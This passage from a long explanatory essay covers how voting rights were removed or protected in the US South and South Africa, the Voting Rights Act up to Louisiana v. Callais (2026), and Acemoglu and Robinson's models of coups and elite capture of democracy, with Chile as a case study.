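Several states had to ask the existing electorate to approve the new restrictions. *Popular Support for Disenfranchisement in the United States* (Gray and Jenkins) examines thirteen such referendums between 1892 and 1911, ten of which passed. Few Black men would have freely voted for a measure that everyone knew was meant to disenfranchise them, so support should have been lowest where most voters were Black, but in Alabama, Arkansas and North Carolina it was highest in those places.

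Bertie County, North Carolina, was 57.6 per cent Black and voted 73.7 per cent in favour in 1900. If Black and white men had voted at the same rate, and almost no Black men had voted yes, 173 per cent of white voters would have had to vote yes. In some Alabama and Arkansas counties, the same calculation gives more than 500 per cent. Either officials invented votes or something kept large numbers of Black men from the polls. Both methods belonged to the first stage, and Democrats used them to win approval for the second.

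Some politicians chose not to risk a referendum. Virginians narrowly agreed in 1900 to call a convention, but its delegates voted 47 to 38 to put the new constitution into force without submitting it to voters. According to one historian whom Gray and Jenkins cite, the delegates did not believe that voters would disenfranchise themselves.

In Maryland, where the count was more honest, voters rejected all three disenfranchising amendments that Democrats proposed, in 1905, 1909 and 1911. Many immigrants feared that the first two would take away their own votes. The third imposed a property test only on men who were not white, and it lost by the widest margin, 83,920 to 46,220. But the legislature had been changing the ballot by ordinary statute since 1901, and Gray and Jenkins (2025) found in *The Dog That Did Not Bark* that these changes significantly reduced turnout. Maryland had two competitive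 parties and no overwhelmingly Black county, so Deep South voters might not have rejected such amendments even in a fair election.

It is hard to say when Black men in the South lost the vote, because many were kept from voting before state constitutions changed. An estimate of the revocation rate based on constitutions alone would be zero for Mississippi until 1890, even though armed men and election officials had already removed thousands of voters there. A formal repeal, or a new constitution that amounts to one, may be the last sign that a right has failed, because opponents often cannot pass it until the people the right protects have stopped voting.

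The second stage still mattered because it made the loss much harder to reverse. As Jones and colleagues point out, a simple majority of legislators could usually repeal a ballot law but not an amendment to a state constitution. In North Carolina, Republican candidates for governor regularly won more than 40 per cent of the vote even after the amendment of 1900, but they did not seriously threaten Democratic control for generations.

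## Voting rights with special legal protection: South Africa and the US Voting Rights Act

Entrenchment, which helped Southern Democrats keep Black men from voting, can also protect the vote. The 1909 statute that created South Africa required a two-thirds vote of Parliament before anyone could take the franchise from Black or Coloured men in the Cape. ("Coloured" in South Africa means people of mixed descent, including descendants of slaves and of the indigenous Khoikhoi.) The US Voting Rights Act of 1965 was an ordinary law that Congress could repeal by a simple majority, but it barred certain states and counties from changing their election rules without federal approval. Opponents got past both protections, but it took them decades.

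### The Cape vote and the two-thirds rule

The British-ruled Cape Colony received a constitution with an elected parliament in 1853. It gave the vote to men of any race who occupied property worth £25 or earned £50 a year. Some Khoikhoi had joined a frontier rebellion two years earlier, and the colony's attorney general, William Porter, said he would rather meet a Khoikhoi man at the hustings than in the wilds with a gun on his shoulder. His reasoning is close to that in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, but poorer white farmers also wanted a low qualification, so fear of revolt was only one of the motives.

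In the 1880s the Cape Colony annexed territory to its east where many Black farmers lived, and white politicians began to worry about their votes. A law of 1887 stopped land held communally from counting towards the property qualification. By the usual estimate, about 20,000 men lost the vote, and Xhosa speakers called the law "sewing up the mouth". In 1892 the Cape parliament raised the property qualification to £75 and required new voters to write their name, address and occupation. Neither law mentioned race, and each needed only a simple majority to pass. In 1909 Black and Coloured men still made up about 21,000 of the Cape's 142,000 voters.

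In 1910 the Cape joined three other colonies in the Union of South Africa. Two of them, the Transvaal and the Orange Free State, let only white men vote, and their leaders would not accept the Cape's rules for the whole country. The South Africa Act of 1909 let each province keep its own franchise and reserved seats in Parliament for white men. Section 35 let Parliament disqualify Cape voters on grounds of race only if two-thirds of the total membership of both houses, sitting together, agreed. Changing the section required the same majority.

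White politicians negotiated this compromise among themselves, so the people whom Section 35 protected were not a party to the promise. A delegation of Black and Coloured leaders, headed by the former Cape prime minister W. P. Schreiner, travelled to London to ask for better terms, but the British Parliament passed the Act almost unchanged.

### How Parliament met the rule in 1936

Section 35 prevented Parliament from disqualifying Black voters, but Parliament could still dilute their votes by adding white voters. In 1930 it gave the vote to white women only, and in 1931 it dropped the property and literacy tests for white men in the Cape. Both laws needed only a simple majority. Together they cut the weight of a Black or Coloured man's vote by roughly half, lowering T in the formula for the value of a vote without taking the vote from anyone.

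Prime Minister J. B. M. Hertzog wanted to remove Black voters altogether. He published a bill in 1926, but it fell short of the required two-thirds majority at a joint sitting of both houses in 1929. In 1934, Hertzog's party merged with most of the main opposition party, led by Jan Smuts, to deal with the economic crisis. The bill needed 127 votes from the two houses' 190 members, and in April 1936 it passed by 169 to 11.

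The new law moved about 11,000 Black voters to a separate roll, and they elected three white members to an assembly of more than 150. Black South Africans in all four provinces also gained an elected advisory council and an indirect say in choosing four white senators. In the same year the government promised to buy more land for Black farmers, but it still had not bought all the land in the 1970s. The exchange reversed the bargain in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, because Black voters lost a political right and received a promise of future policy.

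A Black voter challenged the law. In *Ndlwana v. Hofmeyr* (1937), the country's highest court, the Appellate Division, said that Parliament had been fully sovereign since Britain gave up its power over South African law in 1931, and could follow any procedure it chose. The judges did not need to decide this, because the government had met the two-thirds rule. But their remark suggested that a later government might be free to ignore the rule.

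### Removing Coloured voters, 1951 to 1956

The National Party under D. F. Malan won the 1948 election on a programme of apartheid, with a majority of five seats but fewer votes than its opponents. Nearly 50,000 Coloured men still voted alongside white voters in the Cape. Most supported the opposition United Party, and they could decide the result in several close constituencies. The National Party therefore stood to gain seats by removing them from the shared voters' roll, a policy it also favoured on racial grounds.

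In 1951 the government passed the Separate Representation of Voters Act, which moved Coloured voters to a separate roll with four white representatives. The government was far short of a two-thirds majority in Parliament, so it passed the Act by simple majorities in the two houses sitting separately, relying on what the judges had said in *Ndlwana*.

Four Coloured voters sued, and in March 1952 the Appellate Division unanimously struck down the 1951 Act. Chief Justice Albert Centlivres accepted that Parliament was sovereign but held that, for a change to the Cape vote, the South Africa Act defined Parliament as the two houses sitting together with a two-thirds majority. The houses had passed the 1951 Act separately, so in law Parliament had not passed it.

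The government then passed the High Court of Parliament Act, which let all members of both houses sit as a court and overrule, by a simple majority, any judgment that struck down a statute. Opposition members stayed away. In August 1952 this court restored the 1951 Act, but in November the Appellate Division struck down the law that had created the court. The judges reasoned that Section 35 implied protection by a genuine court, and that this one was simply Parliament.

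Malan accepted both rulings and tried to win the votes he needed. His party won a larger majority in 1953, but joint sittings that year and the next still fell short. His successor, J. G. Strijdom, instead changed the membership of the appeal court and the Senate. A 1955 law required eleven appeal judges to hear any challenge to an Act of Parliament, which let the government appoint several new ones. The Senate Act of the same year enlarged the Senate from 48 members to 89. It also gave the majority party in each province all of that province's seats, which parties had previously shared in proportion to their strength there.

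The table uses the National Party's 94 seats from the 1953 election.

| | Old Senate | Enlarged Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the Assembly | 159 | 159 |
| Senators | 48 | 89 |
| Both houses together | 207 | 248 |
| Votes needed for two-thirds | 138 | 166 |
| National Party, Assembly | 94 | 94 |
| National Party, Senate | about 30 | 77 |
| National Party, total | about 124 | 171 |
| Result | about 14 short | 5 to spare |

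Adding seats is an inefficient way to reach a two-thirds majority. Each new loyal senator gave the government one more vote but raised the number required by two-thirds of a vote, so he narrowed the gap by only a third of a vote. Closing a gap of 14 would have taken 42 new senators, all loyal. The Senate Act created 41 seats, so the government also needed the winner-takes-all rule, which cut the opposition from about 18 senators to 12.

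In February 1956 a joint sitting of Parliament voted 174 to 68 for an Act that approved the removal of Coloured voters. The Act also repealed the protection for the Cape vote and, with one exception, barred courts from reviewing Acts of Parliament.

The Appellate Division upheld the result in *Collins v. Minister of the Interior* that November, by ten judges to one. Centlivres, who had written against the government in 1952, now wrote for the majority. The South Africa Act let Parliament change the composition of the Senate by ordinary law, so each step was lawful, and he thought that combining lawful steps could not make the scheme unlawful, whatever its purpose. Oliver Schreiner, whose father had led the 1909 delegation, dissented, arguing that a Senate designed to supply missing votes was not a house in the sense of Section 35. Most of the older judges agreed with the majority, so the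 new judges did not change the outcome.

The exception in the 1956 Act concerned the equal status of the official languages. The same two-thirds rule had protected English and Dutch since 1910, and Afrikaans since it became an official language in 1925. The government could have used its new majority to repeal that protection too. But English-speaking white South Africans had votes, newspapers and much of the country's industry, and the government left their clause in place and let the courts keep enforcing it. The language right and the voting right had identical legal protection, but only the language right survived, and the people it protected had plenty of power without it.

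Coloured voters had allies. The Torch Commando, a movement of war veterans, organized mass marches against the 1951 Act, and a group of white women later known as the Black Sash protested against the Senate Act. They could not defeat the National Party in a mostly white electorate. Parliament abolished the last seats representing Black voters in 1959 and those representing Coloured voters in 1968. South Africans of all races first voted on equal terms in 1994.

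### How the Voting Rights Act worked

In the United States, the Fifteenth Amendment had long been easy to evade, even though it was almost impossible to repeal. Starting in 1957, Congress tried to enforce it with laws that let the federal government sue officials who discriminated. In her dissent in the Supreme Court case *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), Justice Elena Kagan explains that this failed because whenever a court banned one method of exclusion, officials switched to another that the order did not cover, and the government had to sue again.

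Section 4 of the Voting Rights Act covered places that had used a literacy test or similar device in 1964 and where fewer than half of adults had registered or voted that year. These were Alabama, Georgia, Louisiana, Mississippi, South Carolina, Virginia and part of North Carolina. The Act suspended literacy tests there and let the attorney general send federal examiners, who could register voters when local registrars refused.

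Section 5 of the Act required **preclearance**. A covered state or county could not enforce any new voting rule until the Justice Department or a federal court in Washington approved it, and the state had to prove the change was not discriminatory. Delay now worked against the state, because the old rule stayed in force while officials argued about the new one.

In Mississippi, about 6.7 per cent of eligible Black residents were registered to vote before the Act, and 59.8 per cent were by 1967. Kagan notes that almost as many Black Americans registered in six Southern states in the five years after it passed as in the century before 1965.

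Mississippi's legislature responded in 1966 by letting counties elect their governing boards countywide instead of by district, so that a white majority could win every seat. In 1969 the Supreme Court held that preclearance covered such changes too. Between 1982 and 2006 the Justice Department blocked more than 700 voting changes as discriminatory.

Section 2 of the Act, which applied nationwide and had no expiry date, let voters sue over discriminatory election rules. In *Mobile v. Bolden* (1980), four justices, whose opinion decided the case, read Section 2 as covering only intentional discrimination, which is hard to prove. Congress amended it two years later. The new text banned any practice that "results in" a denial or abridgement of the vote on account of race, but added that no group had a right to seats in proportion to its numbers. Congress also renewed preclearance four times.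 The last renewal, in 2006, was for 25 years, and no senator voted against it.

### Shelby County and the turnout gap

In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down the coverage formula by five votes to four. The Congressional Research Service's *The Voting Rights Act of 1965 at 60 Years* explains that this made preclearance inoperable, although Section 5 remained law. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that Congress could not treat states unequally based on decades-old data. By 2004, 76 per cent of eligible Black residents in Mississippi had registered, compared with 72 per cent of white residents. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg replied that giving up preclearance because it worked was like throwing away an umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet.

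Within hours, Texas announced that it would enforce a voter identification law that preclearance had blocked. North Carolina passed a package of restrictions that summer, and a federal appeals court struck it down three years later for targeting Black voters. Congress could have written a new formula, and the House passed one in 2019 and another in 2021, but neither passed the Senate.

Researchers disagree about how much the ruling affected turnout. The gap between white and Black turnout has grown in most of the country since 2012, so it is more useful to compare places that preclearance covered with similar places that it did not. Kevin Morris and Coryn Grange of the Brennan Center for Justice, which campaigns for voting rights, reported in 2024 that the gap had grown almost twice as fast in the formerly covered places. They estimated that by 2022 it was about 5 percentage points wider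 there than it would have been with preclearance. But Mayya Komisarchik and Ariel White found no fall in minority turnout in the first elections after the ruling, and Kyle Raze found no widening of the gap.

The studies may disagree partly because they cover different years, since the effects of closing polling places or purging rolls can build up over time. Angry voters may also have made an extra effort to vote at first. Even the largest of these estimates is far smaller than the drop in the 1890s, when Louisiana removed nine in ten Black men from its rolls in about a year.

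### Louisiana v. Callais

After *Shelby County*, Section 2 was the main protection left. In *Brnovich v. Democratic National Committee* (2021), the Court made Section 2 much harder to use against rules on how people cast ballots. According to Kagan, no Section 2 lawsuit has overturned such a rule since. Suits over electoral districts remained possible, and Black voters in Alabama won one in 2023.

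*Callais* began with the congressional map that Louisiana's legislature drew after the 2020 census. About a third of the state's residents are Black, and they were a majority in one of the map's six districts. A federal judge found that this probably violated Section 2, so the legislature drew a new map with a second majority-Black district, which ran some 250 miles across the state. A group of voters who described themselves as non-Black then sued, arguing that the new map sorted people by race in violation of the Fourteenth Amendment.

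On 29 April 2026 the Court agreed with them by six votes to three. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that Section 2 had never required the second district, so Louisiana had no good reason to use race in drawing it. He held that a state violates Section 2 only when the evidence supports "a strong inference" of intentional discrimination. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026) sets out what voters who challenge a map must now show:

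- They must produce an alternative map, drawn without using race, that meets all of the state's lawful aims just as well, including its aim of helping one party.
- They must show that Black and white residents vote differently for reasons that party loyalty cannot explain.
- They must rely mainly on evidence of intentional discrimination today rather than in the past.

These requirements matter because the Court ruled in 2019 that federal judges cannot stop legislators from drawing districts for party advantage. In much of the South, most Black voters support Democrats and most white voters support Republicans. A legislature that splits up Black voters can therefore say it was splitting up Democrats. Kagan gives the example of a compact district that is 90 per cent Black, in a state that is otherwise 90 per cent white. If legislators cut the district into six slices and attached each to a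 white district, she argues, Section 2 would no longer stop them.

### Rollback or correction

The majority denied that it was rolling anything back. Alito called the ruling an update that kept the existing legal test in line with the statute and the Constitution. He read Section 2 as guaranteeing minority voters the same chance as anyone else under whatever non-racial criteria a state uses, "nothing less and nothing more". He pointed out that Black voters now take part in elections at similar rates to everyone else, and he called any lack of evidence of present-day discrimination a "cause for celebration". Justice Clarence Thomas went further and argued that Section 2 does not cover districts at all. The Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court strikes down race-based redistricting map in Louisiana* (2026) described the decision as a setback for race-based districts that did not gut Section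 2.

Kagan wrote that the ruling made Section 2 "all but a dead letter". In her view, the majority had brought back the reading that Congress rejected in 1982. The legal scholar Pamela Karlan likewise argued in Just Security that Section 2 now merely restates the constitutional ban on intentional discrimination. Cox (2026), testifying in the Senate for the Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights law organization, said that Congress urgently needed to act.

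The dispute is partly about what the right to vote includes. Nobody in Louisiana lost the right to vote because of *Callais*, and the majority has a serious argument that a government should not sort citizens by race even to help a minority. But Kagan has the better case on the narrower question of whether the law now protects less than it did. Congress changed the text in 1982 so that voters would not have to prove intent, and they must now come close to proving it. Alito also noted that Black turnout exceeded white turnout in two of the last five presidential elections, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. Nationally, those elections were 2008 and 2012, when Barack Obama was a candidate and preclearance was in force.

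The ruling resembles *Reese* and *Cruikshank* in 1876, when the Court also left a voting right in place but made lawyers prove a racial motive. It will be harder to undo than *Bolden* was, because Alito based his reading partly on the limits of Congress's power under the Fifteenth Amendment, so Congress probably cannot just pass the 1982 text again. The Congressional Research Service suggests rules that do not mention race, such as independent commissions to draw districts.

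### What the states did next

Some states acted before the next election. The Supreme Court's order in *No. 25A1197* put the judgment into effect immediately. According to the campaign group No Labels, Louisiana's governor suspended a primary election in which thousands of people had already cast early ballots, and Tennessee divided Memphis to eliminate the state's only majority-minority district. PBS News' *Louisiana passes new congressional map to eliminate majority-Black district* (2026) reported that Louisiana had removed one of its two majority-Black districts by the end of May.

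Courts also reopened cases that minority voters had already won. Black voters in Mississippi did not get the special elections for the state supreme court that they had won in an earlier judgment (Bedillion, 2026, *How the U.S. Supreme Court Erased a Key Voting Rights Win*). In August an appeals court overturned Black voters' 2023 victory over Georgia's maps and sent the case back (Rice, 2026, *Citing Callais, appeals court overturns Black voters’ redistricting win in Georgia*). In October the Supreme Court vacated a finding that a map in Washington State discriminated against Latino voters, and sent that case back too (Hutzler, 2026, *With Voting Rights Act gutted, Supreme Court vacates discrimination finding*).

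Alabama's case is the most troubling for the majority's account, because *Callais* was supposed to leave intentional discrimination unlawful. A lower court had found that the state's preferred map was "tainted by intentional race-based discrimination" and gave candidates whom Black voters preferred no chance. The Supreme Court let Alabama use the new map anyway. But Shomari Figures, the Black Democrat who represented the district, won it again in November, according to NPR's *A blue wave helped offset for now a falling tally* (2026).

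Other candidates besides Figures also did better than the mapmakers intended. Election lawyer Travis Crum says Republicans failed to make the gains they wanted in four of the six Southern states that redrew their maps (Schoenherr, 2026, *WashU Expert*). He credits very high Black turnout, which the ruling helped to provoke. The number of Black House members, including non-voting members, will fall from 63 to 60. According to NPR, the record loss was four, after the 1876 election.

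Black voters punished exclusion at the polls within months. This supports Acemoglu and Robinson's footnote on permanence better than anything in the Southern or French cases. But 2026 was a very good year for Democrats everywhere, and Crum warns that nobody knows whether such turnout will last. States will also have had more time to plan the maps they draw after the 2030 census.

### How much time the protections bought

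If people know that their vote will last exactly n years, it is worth T(1 − βⁿ)/(1 − β) to them. With the same discount factor of 0.95, a vote that lasts 18 years is worth 12T, just enough to prevent the revolution in the earlier illustration. The last column applies the formula to each protection as if people had known at the start how long it would last.

| Protection | In force | Years | Value at the start |
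|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds rule, Black voters in the Cape | 1910–1936 | 26 | 14.7T |
| Two-thirds rule, Coloured voters in the Cape | 1910–1956 | 46 | 18.1T |
| Preclearance | 1965–2013 | 48 | 18.3T |
| Section 2 ban on discriminatory results | 1982–2026 | 44 | 17.9T |

A permanent vote is worth 20T, so all four come fairly close. But entrenchment does not explain all of those years, because for much of the time no government was trying to remove the right. Hertzog published his bill ten years before it passed, and the National Party needed five years to remove Coloured voters. Those periods are better estimates of the delay the two-thirds rule caused, and a five-year delay is worth only 4.5T. The value of T also differed greatly, since Black voters in the Cape could influence only a handful of seats.

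Opponents overcame the protections without repealing them in the way the drafters had feared. Hertzog got a two-thirds majority through a party merger, and Strijdom got one by changing the makeup of the South African Senate. In the United States, presidents appointed justices who read the Constitution differently, and confirming a justice takes only a simple majority of the Senate. A two-thirds requirement is much weaker if a simple majority can decide who sits in the body that votes on it or interprets it.

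Entrenchment slowed down governments that cared about acting legally. Malan could have ignored the judges in 1952 but did not. How much the delay helped voters depended on how many could register in the meantime. The Cape kept its property and literacy tests for Black men, so after 26 years of protection only about 11,000 of them could vote. In Mississippi, Black registration had caught up with white registration by the time the Court disabled preclearance, and those voters were still on the rolls afterwards.

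## Keeping the vote but losing the power: elite capture of democracies

Acemoglu and Robinson's 2000 model cannot explain the reversals in France, Mississippi or the Cape, because it treats the vote as permanent. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) drops that assumption and lets the rich overthrow democracy by force. In their 2008 model, the rich can also leave democracy in place and spend money to regain the influence they lost under it.

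### When a coup pays

The 2001 model keeps the rich elite and the poor majority but makes the danger of revolutions and coups depend on recessions. Both cost less in a recession because people have less income to lose. Under elite rule, the poor may threaten to revolt in a recession, and the elite may have to give them the vote. Under democracy, the elite may take the vote back with a coup during a recession. A coup always succeeds, but it destroys part of everyone's income for that year.

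Let d be the share of a rich person's income that goes to the poor under democracy, and c the share of a year's income that a coup destroys. A recession comes with probability r and cuts incomes to a fraction a of their normal level. A coup during a recession saves each rich person a·d in tax at once. It also saves d in every normal year that follows, until the next recession, when the danger of revolution forces the elite to return the vote. With β again as the discount factor, a coup is worthwhile if

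a·c < a·d + βd(1 − r) / (1 − β(1 − r)).

Suppose that d is 5 per cent, that a recession comes one year in five and halves incomes, and that β is 0.95. These invented numbers produce three kinds of democracy:

- If a coup would destroy more than about 37 per cent of the year's income, it never pays. Voters can set whatever taxes they like, and democracy is "fully consolidated".
- If it would destroy between 28 and 37 per cent, voters can prevent it by cutting taxes during recessions. Acemoglu and Robinson call this democracy "semiconsolidated". The vote survives, but the threat of a coup limits what voters can do with it.
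- If it would destroy less than 28 per cent, even a tax rate of zero during the recession will not prevent it. The country loses democracy in one recession and regains it in the next.

Tax cuts fail in the last case because the poor now have their own commitment problem. They would willingly promise permanently low taxes, but the elite know that taxes will rise again once the recession ends. A constitutional limit on taxes would solve this if nobody could repeal it. Acemoglu and Robinson note that countries can amend their constitutions, and leave open how much such limits are worth.

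Greater inequality makes democracy less stable because it leads poor voters to choose higher taxes. If d were 10 per cent instead of 5, the two cut-offs would double to about 73 and 55 per cent. Even a complete tax holiday could not then stop a coup that destroyed half a year's income, though such a coup would have been pointless with d at 5 per cent.

In the unstable case, the poor lose the vote at a rate of 20 per cent but later regain it. If we ignore the lower incomes of recession years, such a vote is worth about 11T to a poor person, compared with 4.2T for a vote lost for good at the same rate. But 11T is still just short of the 12T needed to prevent the revolution in the earlier illustration. Acemoglu and Robinson deal with this by assuming that even an unstable democracy redistributes enough to satisfy the poor. If it did not, granting the vote would not prevent a revolution.

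The model also makes more precise their old argument that parties and unions protect the vote. People will put effort into a party or a union only if they expect democracy to last long enough to make the effort worthwhile, and that effort then gives more people a reason to defend democracy. The same country could therefore have a lasting democracy or a fragile one, depending on what its citizens expect. French workers may have put little effort into parties and unions before 1850 partly because they had good reason to doubt that the vote would last.

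Argentina is the main example. Universal male suffrage became effective there in 1912, and coups ended democracy in 1930, 1955 and 1976, with returns to elected government in between. Acemoglu and Robinson also argue that land reform can stabilize a democracy in the long run by reducing the inequality that drives high taxes, but that the prospect of reform makes a coup more likely. They cite Guatemala in 1954, Brazil in 1964 and Chile in 1973.

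The wider evidence gives the theory mixed support. *Inequality and Regime Change* (Haggard and Kaufman, 2012) examined each transition to and from democracy between 1980 and 2000 and found conflict over redistribution in just over half of the transitions to democracy. *Inequality and Democratic Survival* (Ansell and Samuels, 2015) associates the collapse of democracies with unequal landholding, but explains it by competition between economic elites rather than by a united elite's fear of poor voters. This explanation is closer to what happened in France in 1851, when the president and the assembly fought over control of the electorate.

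### Buying back lost power

*Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) models how an elite can regain control without a coup, by spending money and effort on de facto power. In the model, a few landowners own all the land in equal shares, a large population works it, and the two groups are in conflict over wages. Landowners bid for workers under competitive rules, but under repressive rules they can push wages down to what a worker could earn working alone, without the landowners' land. Total output is the same in both cases, so the rules affect only how it is divided.

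Each period runs as follows:

1. Each landowner decides how much to spend on the group's power, for example on bribes, lobbying, control of parties or armed men.
2. Chance determines how strong the citizens are, since nobody can predict how well a large population will organize. If the country is a democracy, the citizens also get a fixed advantage from their votes and parties.
3. The stronger side chooses the wage rules for this period and decides whether the country will be a democracy in the next.

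Citizens spend nothing on power because each is one among millions, and no single contribution would change the result. A landowner is one of a few, so his contribution matters, and he keeps spending until spending more would gain him less than it cost.

That unit's benefit to him is the increase in the elite's chance of winning, multiplied by what winning is worth to him. Winning gives him cheap labour now and lets him start the next period without democracy. Neither these two benefits nor the cost of a unit depends on whether the country is a democracy today. He therefore stops spending when the increase in the elite's chance of winning from one more unit falls to a level that is the same in either regime. This happens at the same lead over the citizens in both regimes, so if democracy gives the citizens an advantage, the landowners have to spend more to reach that lead.

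In an example with invented numbers, there are five landowners, and one unit of spending buys one unit of power. Suppose that at a lead of 10, one more unit would raise the elite's chance of winning by 2 percentage points, and that winning is worth 50 units to each landowner. The landowner who buys the extra unit would gain 2% of 50, or 1 unit, and spend 1 unit, so 10 is the best lead. Suppose also that the citizens' strength exceeds 10 in one period out of five, and that democracy gives them an advantage of 4.

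| | Elite rule | Democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Total elite spending | 10 | 14 |
| Citizens' advantage from democracy | 0 | 4 |
| Elite's lead | 10 | 10 |
| Spending by each landowner | 2 | 2.8 |
| Chance that the elite set the wage rules | 80% | 80% |

The elite spend 4 more, which exactly cancels the citizens' advantage, so wages are just as likely to be low as under elite rule. Acemoglu and Robinson call this result **invariance**. Policy still changes whenever the citizens happen to be strong enough, but no more often in a democracy than under elite rule.

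Invariance is a problem for the claim that the vote is a believable promise. If the landowners can cancel the vote's effect on wages, then T, the poor voter's gain per period, is zero, and promising the vote could not prevent a revolution. The poor in the 2000 model would foresee this. The 2008 model avoids the problem by leaving out revolution. Democracy does not raise the wages of citizens who happen to be strong enough to choose it, so the model assumes that they choose it when they are indifferent.

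Democracy still leaves the landowners worse off, because each must spend 0.8 more per period to get the same result. This gives an elite a reason to change the law even when it already controls policy. On this reading, Mississippi's 1890 constitution saved Democrats the extra 4 units they had been spending on fraud and violence.

### Why small elites invest most

Five landowners with large estates each have more reason to spend than ten with estates half the size. In the example, ten landowners would each gain only 25 units from winning, so they would stop spending earlier. If the citizens' strength follows an exponential distribution, the elite's lead would fall from 10 to about 3, and the citizens' chance of winning would rise from 20 to 40 per cent. Each landowner ignores how his spending benefits the others, which hurts the elite more when it has more members.

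The elite also invest more when they have more at stake. If workers can find decent jobs elsewhere, landowners cannot push wages down very far and gain less from controlling politics. Patience also makes the elite more willing to pay for repression, because spending now can keep democracy away later, whereas in many economic models patience leads to better outcomes for everyone.

*Persistence of Power, Elites and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson 2006), the working-paper version of the model, also shows that giving citizens a larger advantage can backfire. The landowners lose more under democracy, so they spend more to avoid it, and their chance of winning rises slightly. But if the advantage is large enough, small amounts of spending by the landowners achieve nothing. Then no landowner will spend anything if he expects the others not to, and democracy can become permanent. The landowners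 might still coordinate on heavy spending, so the same constitution could lead to either outcome.

These effects depend on the model's simplifying assumptions. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that the elite fully offsets the citizens' gain only if democracy adds a fixed amount to the citizens' power and each unit of elite spending buys the same amount of power as the last. With other assumptions, the elite would usually offset only part of the gain. The effect of the elite's size could also be reversed, since a larger elite has more contributors even if each gives less.

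### When the offset is incomplete

The elite cannot fully cancel the vote if democracy makes their spending less effective. Honest courts and a free press, for instance, may make it harder to bribe officials or use armed men. Suppose each unit of spending buys only half a unit of power in a democracy. With the other numbers unchanged and an exponential distribution, citizens would win about a third of the time in a democracy and a sixth of the time under elite rule, so the vote now affects wages. But citizens' chance of winning under elite rule is down from a fifth in the earlier example, because the landowners have more to fear from democracy and spend more to prevent it.

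The offset is also incomplete if policies are slow to reverse. An elite that regains power after a period of democracy may face union contracts or a new labour law already in force. Because regaining power brings less at first, landowners in a democracy spend less on trying to regain it. In both versions of the model, a country that is democratic today is more likely to be democratic tomorrow than one under elite rule.

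Captured democracy appears when changing the constitution takes more power than changing the wage rules. A landowning elite that is only somewhat stronger than the citizens can then impose low wages but cannot end elections. In the example, if overthrowing democracy takes 15 more units of power than setting wages, the elite would impose low wages in about 81 per cent of democratic periods but could abolish democracy in only about 16 per cent. Under elite rule, it would impose low wages slightly less often, in about 80 per cent of periods, because it would no longer have the extra reason to spend that comes from hoping to abolish democracy.

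This result also depends on citizens valuing democracy for reasons other than wages, which the 2006 version assumes. Otherwise they would not choose a democracy that paid them slightly less. The assumption seems plausible, since people may want the vote for dignity or for protection against the police. But it changes what citizens are promised with the vote, because a landowner can then keep the promise of elections in full while giving up very little money.

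In the model, a reform works best against capture if it both limits the elite's methods and reduces what they gain from control. Acemoglu and Robinson apply this to the American South after the Second World War. By the end of the 1950s, machines were picking half the cotton in the main cotton states, and many Black workers had left for the North. Planters therefore had less need for cheap labour when the civil rights movement and the Voting Rights Act made it harder to suppress the vote. The timing fits this explanation, but so many things changed together that nobody can tell how much each contributed.

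### Landlords and the secret ballot in Chile

Chile is one of the clearest tests, because a change in voting procedure removed one of the elite's methods without changing who owned the land. Many farm workers were *inquilinos*, tenants who lived on an estate and received a house and a plot in return for their labour. They could expect to be worse off anywhere else, so they took the threat of eviction seriously.

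Before 1958, Chile's parties printed their own ballots. A landlord could give his tenants the right ballot, take them to the polling station and make sure they put it in the box. A reform that year introduced a single official ballot, which voters received at the polling station and marked in private. Landlords could still evict a tenant but could no longer tell how he had voted.

Jean-Marie Baland and James Robinson (2008), in *Land and Power*, compared votes across Chilean localities before and after the reform. Before the reform, right-wing parties, which traditionally represented landowners, did much better where more farm workers were tenants of this kind. Afterwards the difference disappeared. If tenants had supported the right out of conviction, or because rural people were conservative, a new kind of ballot paper would not have changed their votes.

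Their later study, *The Political Value of Land* (2012), estimates what this control was worth. Land prices fell by about 26 per cent after the reform in areas where landlords had controlled many tenants' votes, so buyers had apparently been paying for the votes as well as the land. The estimate is useful because it puts a price on de facto power, which researchers can usually only infer from its effects. But buyers may also have expected the reform to lead to land redistribution, in which case part of the fall reflects the risk of losing the land itself.

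The reform also made registration compulsory in practice, and the electorate almost doubled, from about 1.5 million in 1958 to 2.9 million in 1964. The new voters make national results harder to interpret. In the 1965 election, the two traditional right-wing parties won about an eighth of the vote and 9 of the 147 seats in the lower house. Two years later, Congress passed a far-reaching land reform.

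The secret ballot made Chilean landlords' old method useless, and they lacked the equally good substitute they would have had under invariance. Some eventually turned to force instead. Many landowners supported the military coup of 1973, and Acemoglu and Robinson's 2001 paper reports that 43 per cent of the land expropriated under President Salvador Allende went back to its former owners or otherwise left the reform. The coup had other causes as well, including very high inflation and the Cold War. Still, Chile suggests that capture and coups are substitutes, and that an elite may tolerate democracy as long as it can control the result.

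### Constitutions written by outgoing autocrats

An elite can also write its advantages into the rules before it gives up power. In *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy*, Michael Albertus and Victor Menaldo (2018) found that more than two-thirds of the countries that became democracies after the Second World War began with a constitution that the outgoing regime had written.

Chile is again an example. General Augusto Pinochet's government wrote the 1980 constitution, which was still in force when elected civilians took office in 1990. The centre-left coalition had won 22 of the 38 elected seats in the Senate, but nine appointed senators left it without a majority. The electoral system gave each district two seats, and a list had to win twice as many votes as its nearest rival to take both. A list with just over a third of the vote could therefore win half the seats. Chile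 did not abolish the appointed seats until 2005, and its first election without the two-seat system was in 2017.

In *Gaming Democracy* (2014), Albertus and Menaldo tested whether such rules affect redistribution, using worldwide data from 1972 to 2008. Democratization led to more redistribution only where the old elite were politically weak at the time, for example because they faced a threat of revolution. Redistribution was also greater where the new democracy had its own constitution instead of one inherited from the outgoing elite. The results held for three measures of redistribution.

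It is hard to say how much of this the constitutions caused. Autocrats strong enough to dictate a constitution probably also have rich allies and a loyal army, which might have limited redistribution under any rules. To address this, Albertus and Menaldo used instrumental variables, which are outside factors that affect the constitution but don't directly affect redistribution. Such factors are hard to find for a whole political system.

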